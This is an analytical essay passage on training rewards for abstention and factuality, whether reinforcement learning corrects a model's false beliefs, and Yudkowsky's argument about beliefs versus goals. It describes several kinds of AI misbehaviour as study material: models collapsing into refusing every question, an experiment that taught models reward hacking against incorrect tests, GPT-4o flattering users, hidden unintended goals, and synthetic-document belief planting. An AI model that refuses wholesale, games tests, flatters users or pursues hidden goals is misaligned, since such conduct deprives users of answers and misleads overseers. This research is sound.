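Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, use a reward that sharpens this conflict. On an unanswerable question, their model earns 0.3 for declining and 1 if it also identifies what is missing. On an answerable question, it earns 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". They report that their 3-billion-parameter model became much better at handling unanswerable questions while keeping its performance on answerable ones. This reward is sensible for training a model to spot a missing premise, but on a question about an obscure birthday it would score a wild guess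 above "I don't know".

### Paying for "I don't know"

Rewards can teach a model to decline when it lacks a fact only if the model's own chance of being right determines whether answering or declining earns more. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable r for "I don't know". Answering therefore has the higher expected reward when the model's chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. They trained two small instruction-tuned models on four-option medical entrance exam questions, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option.

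| Reward for declining | Answering pays above | Qwen-3-4B: right, wrong, declined | Granite-3.3-2B: right, wrong, declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 65.4%, 27.3%, 7.3% | 44.8%, 48.6%, 6.6% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6%, 39.3%, 0% | 49.1%, 50.8%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0%, 33.3%, 6.5% | 46.4%, 46.4%, 7.0% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7%, 27.0%, 16.0% | 15.0%, 6.0%, 78.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0%, 10.3%, 41.0% | 0%, 0%, 100% |

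How often the models decline closely follows the threshold set by the reward. At a reward of −0.5 for declining, even a random pick among four options does as well as declining, and neither model declined at all. At 0.3, the Qwen model's wrong and right answers both fell by 17 points, so about half the questions it newly declined were ones it would have got right. That trade is reasonable under this reward, which favors declining whenever the model has less than a 65% chance of being right, but it is a poor one for a user who would rather have the answers.

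Granite collapsed into refusing everything because that earned a higher reward than answering everything. Declining every question earns 0.3, while answering every question would earn about −0.06 on average, since Granite would be right slightly less than half the time. The best policy would be to answer only the questions it is very likely to get right. But once all eight rollouts in a group decline, they all have the same reward, so the group gives no training signal to start answering again. The rewards favored refusal less for Qwen, which would earn 0.35 by answering everything.

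Training did not increase either model's right answers by more than chance could explain. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so each percentage has a standard error of around 5 points.

On open-ended mathematics problems, the same method did not teach Granite to decline. Before training, the model wrote "I don't know" in 0.03% of its answers, so only about one in 400 groups of eight answers would contain it. Entrenched errors persist for the same reason, except that the response missing from the samples is the correct answer rather than an admission of ignorance. Granite's mathematics score did rise, from 46% to 66%, because the reward trained that skill directly.

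Jha and colleagues got around the obstacle with a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning, in which they replaced a random 30% of the reference answers with "I don't know". The model then declined 39% of the mathematics problems, got 26% wrong, and got only 35% right. Teaching it to decline only the questions it had failed gave worse results, apparently because those questions made up about 60% of the supervised examples and the model never recovered.

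### KnowRL

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, also tried to make the model's reasoning factually accurate. A right answer earns 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. The model also earns up to 1 point for the share of factual statements in its reasoning that a knowledge base supports, and gains or loses 1 point for its format. If only the answer reward is counted, answering earns more on average than refusing when the chance of being right is above (1 + 1)/(2 + 1), or two thirds.

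In their main result, wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 78.00% to 57.67% for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, while refusals rose from 20.33% to 40.67%. Subtracting both from 100% leaves right answers at about 1.67% before and after, or 5 of 300 questions, so all of the improvement came from refusing more often. Supervised training of the same model had roughly the opposite effect, raising right answers to 7.67% and wrong answers to 83.33%.

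In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce KnowRL and four other methods. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the KnowRL model that Ren and colleagues released scored 5.71%, up from 2.00% for the original model, which is close to the published gain. But this score counts only the questions a model attempted. The original model answered 9 of 449 correctly, and the KnowRL model answered 2 of 35.

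| Change in answers (share of all questions) | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowRL, published test | 1.7% to 1.7% | 78.0% to 57.7% | 20.3% to 40.7% |
| KnowRL, released model retested | 1.8% to 0.4% | 88.0% to 6.6% | 10.2% to 93.0% |
| Supervised training, published test | 1.7% to 7.7% | 78.0% to 83.3% | 20.3% to 9.0% |

When Amatya and colleagues ran the training themselves, the model ended up refusing 97 to 100% of the questions in four of the five runs. In the fifth, which combined supervised training beforehand with a lower learning rate, it refused about 0.2%.

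They attribute the collapse to the supervised stage and the learning rate, but the reward also clearly favors it. An attempt with a 20% chance of success earns −0.4 on average and a refusal earns 1, so a model that rarely knows the answer should refuse nearly always. The surprising run is therefore the fifth, whose average reward stayed at about −0.64, far below what refusing would have earned. Most likely, the model refused too rarely to learn that refusing earns more. So a reward that seems to offer fine control over caution can in practice produce a model that refuses almost everything or almost nothing, depending on settings unrelated to what the model knows.

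### Rewards for long answers

Long answers give a model a third option between answering and declining, because it can leave out a doubtful detail. Xilun Chen and colleagues built a reward for this in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. As Amatya and colleagues describe it, software splits the answer into T separate claims and looks for evidence for each. If it finds support for S of them, the main part of the reward is

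S / (1 + T)

Other terms reward the number of supported claims and the relevance of the answer. An answer with 20 claims, 12 of them supported, scores 12/21, or 0.57. If the model drops six of the unsupported claims, the score rises to 12/15, or 0.80, with no change in what the model knows. If it then adds six claims it is sure of, the score reaches 18/21, or 0.86.

On a set of factual instructions, the share of claims with support rose from 60.2% to 79.7%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose from 30.7 to 36.9, which implies that unsupported claims fell from roughly 20 per answer to 9. This is the only one of these repairs for which the published results show clearly more true statements as well as fewer false ones. That would be good evidence of better recall on a fixed list of questions, but here the model chooses what to mention, so it can also improve these numbers by talking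 about things it already knows well.

A related weakness is that the reward counts true claims even if they have little to do with the question. Amatya and colleagues found such filler in about two fifths of the long biographies. Every method that wrote at length produced it, and this reward increased with the amount of filler.

Their own rerun did not reproduce the gains. The share of claims that were supported rose by one to three percentage points, and the number of supported claims fell, from 12.1 to 10.9 in biographies. But they trained a small adapter instead of the full model, for only about a tenth of the published number of steps, so the rerun is weak evidence about the method at full scale.

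They also applied all five methods to the same instruction-tuned Llama model and compared the results on common tests. None of the trained models was significantly better than the original at short questions. On SimpleQA, the model trained with Chen and colleagues' reward refused 41% of questions, down from 81%, while its right answers rose from 3.4% to 5.2% and its wrong ones from 15% to 53%. Nearly all of that change was already present after the supervised training that preceded the rewards.

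### Errors that the model is sure of

Rewards for declining to answer depend on the model being uncertain, and not every false belief is uncertain. DeepSeek-V3 gave varying guesses at Kalai's birthday, which is a usable sign that it should have declined. The invented chemist from Lund is a harder case because the model answers "Stockholm" almost every time, which gives little sign of uncertainty.

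*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tests one way to reduce hallucination on four frontier models. The model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy under ordinary scoring. It would catch most of the invented birthdays but not "Stockholm", because the model would give that answer both times.

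An abstention reward could penalise "Stockholm" directly if the training questions included this chemist. For the many confident errors outside those questions, the model would have to learn that its confidence is misplaced even though nothing in its own answers indicates this. Ravikumar conjectures that honesty training helps mainly where a model can detect its own uncertainty, and less where it is confident. The threshold rule would lead us to expect this, but nobody has tested it directly on entrenched factual errors.

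### How much do current models guess?

Artificial Analysis designed its factual test to score knowledge and restraint together. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if confident. Besides accuracy and the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all that are not right, the test has a net score. For c right and i wrong answers to n questions, with refusals and partly right answers counting as zero, it is

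net score = 100 · (c − i) / n

The net score applies a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 50%. In November 2025 the best net score was 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero, which is what a model would score by declining every question.

The top models have improved a lot since then. On version 1.1, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version has harder questions, which lower most models' scores, so the true improvement is probably larger than the rise in scores.

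The published measures are enough to work out how the first and third models earn their scores. Fable 5.1 has 68% of answers right and a net score of 46, so it must have 68 − 46 = 22% wrong. That is 22 of the 32 questions per hundred that it did not get right, a hallucination rate of about 69%. Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%. If its accuracy is c percent, then

c − 0.11 · (100 − c) = 54

which gives an accuracy of about 59% and about 5% wrong answers. The table adds the scores that the two would have under other penalties, if they gave the same answers.

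| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | 54 | 45 |

Fable 5.1 gives more correct answers, but Carbon is far less likely to give a wrong one. Carbon is better when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one.

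Carbon shows that a model can know a great deal and still rarely guess. We can't tell which training caused this because, as with o1 and o3, the two finished products may differ in much more than one training method.

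## How much of what a model believes is ever tested by feedback?

Many of a model's confident errors never reduce its reward, because no training task depends on them. The number of these errors matters for more than factual accuracy, because a well-known argument about the dangers of advanced AI depends on the premise that feedback from the world will correct a system's false beliefs but not its bad goals.

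### "Reality hits back"

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this argument in point 21 of *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argues that questions such as what the environment is really like, and how to find out, have something like a single answer, so even a simple training process will push a system toward it. When a system has a wrong belief, it makes wrong predictions, and "reality hits back". A system that updates its beliefs badly also makes poor predictions, and gradient descent corrects the way it updates. Yudkowsky says goals have no such single answer. Many different goals are stable and consistent, and training does not penalize a goal that agrees with the intended one on the training cases but departs from it elsewhere.

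Yudkowsky argues that once capabilities begin to generalise, they generalise further than alignment does. He cites human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection favoured only those who left more descendants, yet by the time humans could reach the Moon, their motives no longer matched that objective. In point 22, he adds that a fairly simple core structure explains why complicated minds work at all, and that good values have no comparable core.

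Knowledge that the training tasks never use looks like a counterexample to the claim that feedback corrects a model's beliefs. If a model can learn to solve competition problems while still wrongly calling Fermat a monk, feedback has not tested that belief. How much this weakens the argument depends on which beliefs it needs feedback to correct.

### Correcting beliefs or correcting methods

The rewards that make a model more capable do not directly correct idle errors, which are mistakes in knowledge its tasks never use. This counts directly against the view that feedback corrects a model's beliefs and that a very capable system will therefore end up with an accurate picture of the world.

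On the other reading, feedback corrects the methods by which a system forms beliefs, such as drawing inferences, weighing evidence and searching its memory, and the system can then use those methods to correct particular beliefs when it needs to. Idle errors are largely compatible with this reading, because a system with good methods can still have them, just as a good historian can have the wrong date for a battle outside their period. This reading is also the more natural way to defend the argument. A developer who wanted a system to understand the economy would give it sound reasoning and a way to look for data rather than have it memorise a long list of figures. The reading also fits the view of Zhang and colleagues that reinforcement learning mainly improves how a model navigates what it already stores.

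But a task uses only some of a model's methods, so methods can go unused too. One that matters here is questioning what one already believes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in models and then gave one model time to reconsider. Their technique, synthetic document finetuning, trains a model to predict tens of thousands of machine-written articles, papers and other documents that treat a falsehood as true. One falsehood was that the standard temperature for baking cakes is 450°F instead of 350°F.

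Slocum and colleagues planted six such facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and told it to think critically about whether its knowledge was reliable and whether it contained contradictions. They tried four ways of making it think for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, and none consistently weakened the false beliefs. In one transcript, the model wrote that 350°F is common advice but still answered 450°F. They suspect that current reasoning training gives models no incentive to criticise firmly held beliefs. That is plausible, since competition problems reward a model for rechecking its algebra but hardly ever for doubting its memory. However, they ran this test on only one model and did not compare it with a version without reasoning training, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

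Feedback improves the methods that the training tasks use, but a model can become much better at proving theorems without becoming any better at noticing that it has someone's birthplace wrong.

### Can training penalise bad goals too?

A common objection is that there is no asymmetry between beliefs and goals. The developer decides what earns a reward, and a low score has the same effect on the weights whether it follows a false theorem or cruel advice. If half of all training examples are scored on how the model treats people, bad preferences will reduce its reward as much as bad mathematics. The feedback can also become more detailed as the model improves. A model that has learned never to disclose medical records would lose reward for refusing patients who ask for their own, and would learn the exception.

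*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that rewarding a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios leads to improvements that extend beyond the training domains and persist under adversarial pressure. The traits included truthfulness and epistemic humility, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models broadly safer and harder to manipulate*. The article also reports that the scenarios made up only a small share of the reinforcement learning data and that the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks.

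The best reply is that rewards can shape behaviour but can't detect the goal behind it. Suppose one model's goal is for patients to recover, and another has an unrelated goal but has concluded that helping patients will achieve it. Both give the same advice in training and earn the same reward, so no update favours the model with the intended goal. The 53 benchmarks don't show which goal a model has, because they also score behaviour. Rewards for good conduct also usually depend on human judgement, and Yudkowsky argues in point 20 that human raters make systematic errors, which a model trained on their ratings will learn to reproduce.

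This reply concedes more than it seems to, because the same problem arises for hidden goals and for beliefs the tasks never use. Two models that disagree about Fermat's profession earn the same reward on number theory problems, so the training cases can't distinguish them.

A false belief that the training tasks never use is easier to correct later than an unintended goal, as long as the system's methods include revising what it already believes. If such a system comes across the parish register that lists the invented chemist's birth in Lund, it has its own reason to stop saying "Stockholm", because a false belief about the chemist is unlikely to serve any goal it has. But learning what its developers wanted does not give a system with an unintended goal a reason to want the same thing.

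### Pretraining tests agreement with text

Yudkowsky's argument is about predictive losses, and pretraining is the stage that uses one. Pretraining covers far more facts than any later stage, but it compares the model's predictions with text, not with the world. Suppose 100 pages mention the chemist's birthplace, and 95 of them wrongly say Stockholm while the other five correctly say Lund. A model that gives "Stockholm" a probability of 95% and "Lund" 5% has an average penalty of 0.20 on that word. A model that gives "Lund" 99% and "Stockholm" 1% has an average penalty of 4.4, so gradient descent would move it toward the wrong answer.

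If the five correct pages are scholarly ones that cite the parish register, a model can learn to predict "Lund" on similar pages and "Stockholm" elsewhere, and so store both. Earlier work that Slocum and colleagues review suggests that when claims conflict, models favour those that appear more often or come from sources that look trustworthy. A plain question about the birthplace resembles the common pages more than the scholarly ones, so the model would probably still answer "Stockholm".

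Slocum and colleagues' experiments show how thoroughly a model can absorb a falsehood from repeated text. In most of them, they trained Llama 3.3 70B, an instruction-tuned model, on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Most of the 24 false beliefs they planted affected more than the model's answers to direct questions. They tested a belief about the temperature for baking cakes by asking for smart-oven software, safety procedures for commercial bakeries and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Most of the beliefs also survived when the model was told to answer from common sense because it had just been trained on something false, and when another model pointed out contradictions over four rounds of debate.

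The exceptions were falsehoods that clashed with basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage asserting it. Yudkowsky's argument fits this case, because a false law of gravity conflicts with much other text about planets, tides and satellites. Many long-tail facts, such as a person's birthplace, are so isolated that a false version conflicts with almost nothing, and the rest of what a model has learned gives it little help in finding the error.

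### Outcome rewards test what someone chose to check

Outcome rewards can test a belief against something other than text, but only if the belief affects the reward. Suppose a coding task asks for a smart oven program with a preset for cakes, and the unit tests check that the program starts, holds the chosen temperature and switches off on time. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F can set the preset to that temperature and pass every test. The preset would ruin a cake, but the error doesn't affect the reward. To penalise it, the test author would have to know the right temperature and think to check it.

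Rewards that look similar can test different things. If a program controlled a real oven and a sensor scored how well the cake baked, setting the oven to 450°F would lower the score even if nobody involved knew the right temperature.

### Search can succeed without correcting the error

An agent with a search tool can earn a reward for an answer that its weights don't contain. It can look up the chemist's biography, read "Lund" and answer correctly, but it would still answer "Stockholm" without the tool.

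Search agents are usually not trained to predict the text of the pages they retrieve. *Search-R1* (2025) and *R1-Searcher* (2025), two methods for teaching models to search by reinforcement learning, both mask retrieved passages, leaving those tokens out of the training loss. *R1-Searcher* explains that the model is not supposed to generate the documents. *Search-R1* compared training with and without the mask and found that masking gave better and more stable results.

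The agent's own words still receive credit. If attempts that found the biography succeed and the others fail, the update makes "Lund" more likely, but in a context where the page has just supplied it. The easiest thing for the model to learn from this is to copy from the page. Because all contexts share the same weights, the update might also change the answer the model gives from memory, but the model can earn the reward without that change.

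*AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) retested the published Search-R1 model, a search agent trained from the base model Qwen2.5-7B, with and without search. With search available, it searched on every question and gave an exactly correct answer to 39.4%. When it had to answer from memory, it got 27.6%. So on at least 11.8% of the questions, it succeeded with search but failed without it. Some of those failures may only reflect unusual wording or bad luck, but in the rest, the model answered correctly with search even though its own knowledge of the fact was missing, latent or false.

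A model that had practised answering the same kinds of question without search also scored 27.6% from memory. Search training therefore seems to have left recall no worse than direct practice did. But the comparison includes no untrained model, so we can't tell whether either kind of training improved or damaged recall.

A model can come to rely more on search as training continues. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, tracked questions that Qwen3-4B had answered correctly early in training, grouped by whether it had used zero, one or two searches. Over the next 220 training steps, the number of searches rose substantially in all three groups, and misleading search results led the model to answer some of these questions wrongly.

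Their remedy was to sample attempts both with and without search for each training question, which gives four possible outcomes.

| With search | From memory | What the comparison suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model didn't need to search |
| Right | Wrong | The model succeeds despite a missing, latent or false fact |
| Wrong | Right | Searching led the model away from something it knew |
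| Wrong | Wrong | Neither route gives a correct attempt to learn from |

The model was trained to reproduce a successful attempt from memory whenever there was one, and otherwise the successful attempt with the fewest searches. It made 18% fewer searches than with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its accuracy was 1.85 points higher. In a run with a second model, the share of questions it could answer both from memory and by searching grew by 4.2 points between the first and last 40 steps, while the share it could answer neither way fell by 5.8 points. The model apparently learned to answer more from memory, as one would expect when training includes practice at recall. These shares come from the training questions, though, so the model may just have learned some of their answers.

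*MMSearch-R1* (2025) also found that a model answered more questions correctly without searching after reinforcement learning, and attributed this to better use of internal knowledge. This is weak evidence of better recall, because the number also rises when a model stops looking up facts it already knew. Some developers deliberately try to store retrieved facts in the model. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a method called R1-Searcher++ rewrites retrieved facts as if the model had recalled them, so that the model needs fewer searches later. A component like this could correct the chemist's birthplace in the weights, but it would do so by showing the model the answer, as supervised training does.

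Teaching a model to search during pretraining makes it rely even more on retrieved pages and less on memory. *Search From the Start* (Ponkshe, Je and colleagues, 2026) inserted search queries and results into pretraining documents and masked the results. Without search, the resulting models answered fewer questions correctly than conventionally pretrained ones. When given a page, they followed it more closely, even if the researchers had altered it to support a falsehood, such as that Einstein was born in 1889 instead of 1879. Part of the memory loss may come from the experiment's design, because both kinds of model were trained with about the same amount of computation and the conventional ones could use all of it on the original documents. Still, when a model relies on a page, the accuracy of its answer depends on that page, regardless of what is stored in its weights.

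This makes it hard to infer anything about stored errors from an agent's score. *What Broke & Why* describes two agents with identical accuracy, one that reads what it finds and one that ignores the search tool and answers from memory. Strong systems also vary in how much they rely on search and memory. With its tools switched off, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4% on BrowseComp, a test designed for web search, and *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that search added 49.4 points. Search tasks do use some of what a model remembers, but an agent can do well on them despite many gaps and errors in its memory.

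### Would broader tasks or real use test more?

A wider range of training tasks would exercise more facts, but rare ones would be the last to benefit. If a task depends on a given fact with probability f, the chance that at least one of M tasks does is

1 − (1 − f)ᴹ

If a model is trained on a million tasks, a fact that matters in one of every 100,000 tasks is almost certain to come up at least once. A fact that matters once in a million tasks has a 63% chance, and one that matters once in 100 million has a 1% chance. Even when a fact does come up, once is far too few times to correct an entrenched error.

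A popular model handles far more requests in use than in training, so feedback from real use could reach rarer facts. It would also concentrate on the facts that people need most often. But approval buttons measure whether an answer pleases the user, which may have little to do with whether it is true. *AGI Ruin*'s point about raters applies here, since a user who believes that the chemist came from Stockholm will approve of the answer "Stockholm". *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a polemical forum post, blames GPT-4o's flattery on training with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and notes that OpenAI had to withdraw an update that flattered users too much.

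Practical results are a better test because they don't depend on what the user believes. A chemical reaction fails if the model has a melting point wrong, and a repaired program crashes if the model has misremembered how a library behaves. But a long project yields one result for hundreds of assumptions, which gives very little information about any one of them. An agent can also look up the melting point first, and then the result tests the reference work and not the model's memory. Training on practical results would probably correct some facts that people's work often depends on and leave most of the rarely needed ones untested.

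### Does a planted falsehood survive reinforcement learning?

The most direct test would be to plant a false fact in a model, reward the model for solving unrelated math and coding problems, and then ask about the fact again. No published experiment appears to have done this with a simple false fact. The policy gradient argument predicts that the model would mostly keep the false belief, apart from drift caused by updates to shared weights. Several related experiments only partly test this prediction.

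OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) comes closest in design. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model, about the size of o4-mini, on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, and another copy on the same number about AI systems that behave badly. A third copy received neither set. They then gave all three supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

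Afterwards, the researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions about how an AI should act, including the questions used to write the documents. The copy trained on good behaviour chose the best options most often, and the copy trained on bad behaviour did so least often. The gap narrowed on questions less like the documents, and it largely disappeared in realistic conversations and agent tasks. So long training with rewards on other subjects did not erase what the documents had taught, at least on questions that closely resembled them. But the documents described conduct, and training can change which actions a model chooses for reasons that wouldn't affect its memory of a fact such as someone's birthplace. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which introduced this kind of document training, also found lasting effects, but its later stages used supervised training and pairs of better and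 worse answers, without verifiable rewards.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking (passing a test without solving the problem) as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model then defended this view even in adversarial debates. Next, they used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which taught the model to cheat. Models that learn to cheat like this often start to misbehave in other settings, and the researchers hoped that the planted view would prevent this. Instead, it made this worse, and runs with the planted view scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without it.

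About 19,000 other documents had the intended effect. They described reward hackers as preferring consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. The original model did not make this connection. Neither the documents nor learning to cheat had much effect alone, but a model that was trained on the documents and also learned to cheat gave markedly more consequentialist answers. The planted association had therefore survived reinforcement learning and influenced its outcome. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more reliably than override an old one, and that a model may state a belief that doesn't govern how it learns later.

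Neither experiment settles whether reinforcement learning corrects knowledge that its tasks never use. The planted material and the rewarded task were both about cheating, so the knowledge was relevant to the task. The reinforcement learning also lasted only 24 steps, and the researchers measured the model's stated opinion before that training but not after.

Other work shows what could go wrong in a direct test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) implanted beliefs in models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. In early trials, the models stated the belief when asked directly but often failed to act on it in tasks. A test that relied on direct questions alone could therefore overstate how strongly a model held the belief in the first place. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that planted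 facts, including the cake temperature, leave recognisable marks in a model's internal activity. Using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text reduces those marks but also affects how strongly the model believes the fact. Errors picked up in pretraining may lack such marks and respond differently to later training, so a thorough experiment would track natural errors alongside planted ones.

### Why the tested share has no number yet

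It would be useful to know what percentage of a model's beliefs feedback ever tests, but nobody can yet calculate it. A definition shows what is missing. Give each belief i its own values of m, p₁ and p₀ from the earlier single-fact model: how often it comes up in rollouts, and the chances of success with the right version and the wrong one. Then one possible definition of the tested share is

T = Σᵢ wᵢ · [ mᵢ · (p₁ᵢ − p₀ᵢ) > ε ] / Σᵢ wᵢ

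where the square brackets equal 1 if the condition inside them holds and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is the importance of the belief, and ε is the smallest effect on the average reward that counts as a test.

Computing the sum requires a list of beliefs, but beliefs have no natural unit. "Fermat was a lawyer" and "Fermat was not a monk" could count as one belief or two. A model that can compare numbers has, in a sense, a separate belief about every pair, and including those would push T close to 100% as soon as one task tested the rule. Restricting the list to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays and publication dates, avoids this problem, but the facts still have to be weighted. T will be small if every fact counts equally, because most facts are obscure, but it could be much larger for the same model if facts are weighted by how often people ask about them. Both weightings are reasonable, so a percentage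 would mean little unless the weights were reported with it.

Researchers also can't determine the difference p₁ᵢ − p₀ᵢ by reading a model's rollouts. A fact can appear in every solution without affecting the result, as Fermat's profession does, or affect the result without appearing in the text. To measure the difference, they have to change the belief and run the tasks again. They could use synthetic documents to plant the false version in one copy of a model, and give another copy an equal number of documents supporting the true version, so that the two differ as little as possible in other respects. They would then run both copies on the training tasks, with and without search, since a fact may matter only when the model can't look it up.

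The effects would often be too small to see in an average score. Suppose a belief comes up in one task in a hundred, and the wrong version lowers success on that task from 80% to 20%. Average success falls by 0.6 percentage points. If the models otherwise succeed about half the time, detecting that drop with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would take over 100,000 attempts by each copy. Testing only on tasks where the belief comes up would take about ten attempts each, but someone would first have to find those tasks for each belief.

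The researchers would also need the training tasks, which leading developers don't usually publish, so an open model family such as Olmo 3 is a more practical place to start. A study could sample a few hundred facts of varying rarity and estimate whether the rewards depend on each one. It could then run the reinforcement learning and ask the model about every fact again, many times and in several ways. Asking again is necessary because feedback can test a belief without correcting it, as in the example of the chemist's birthplace.
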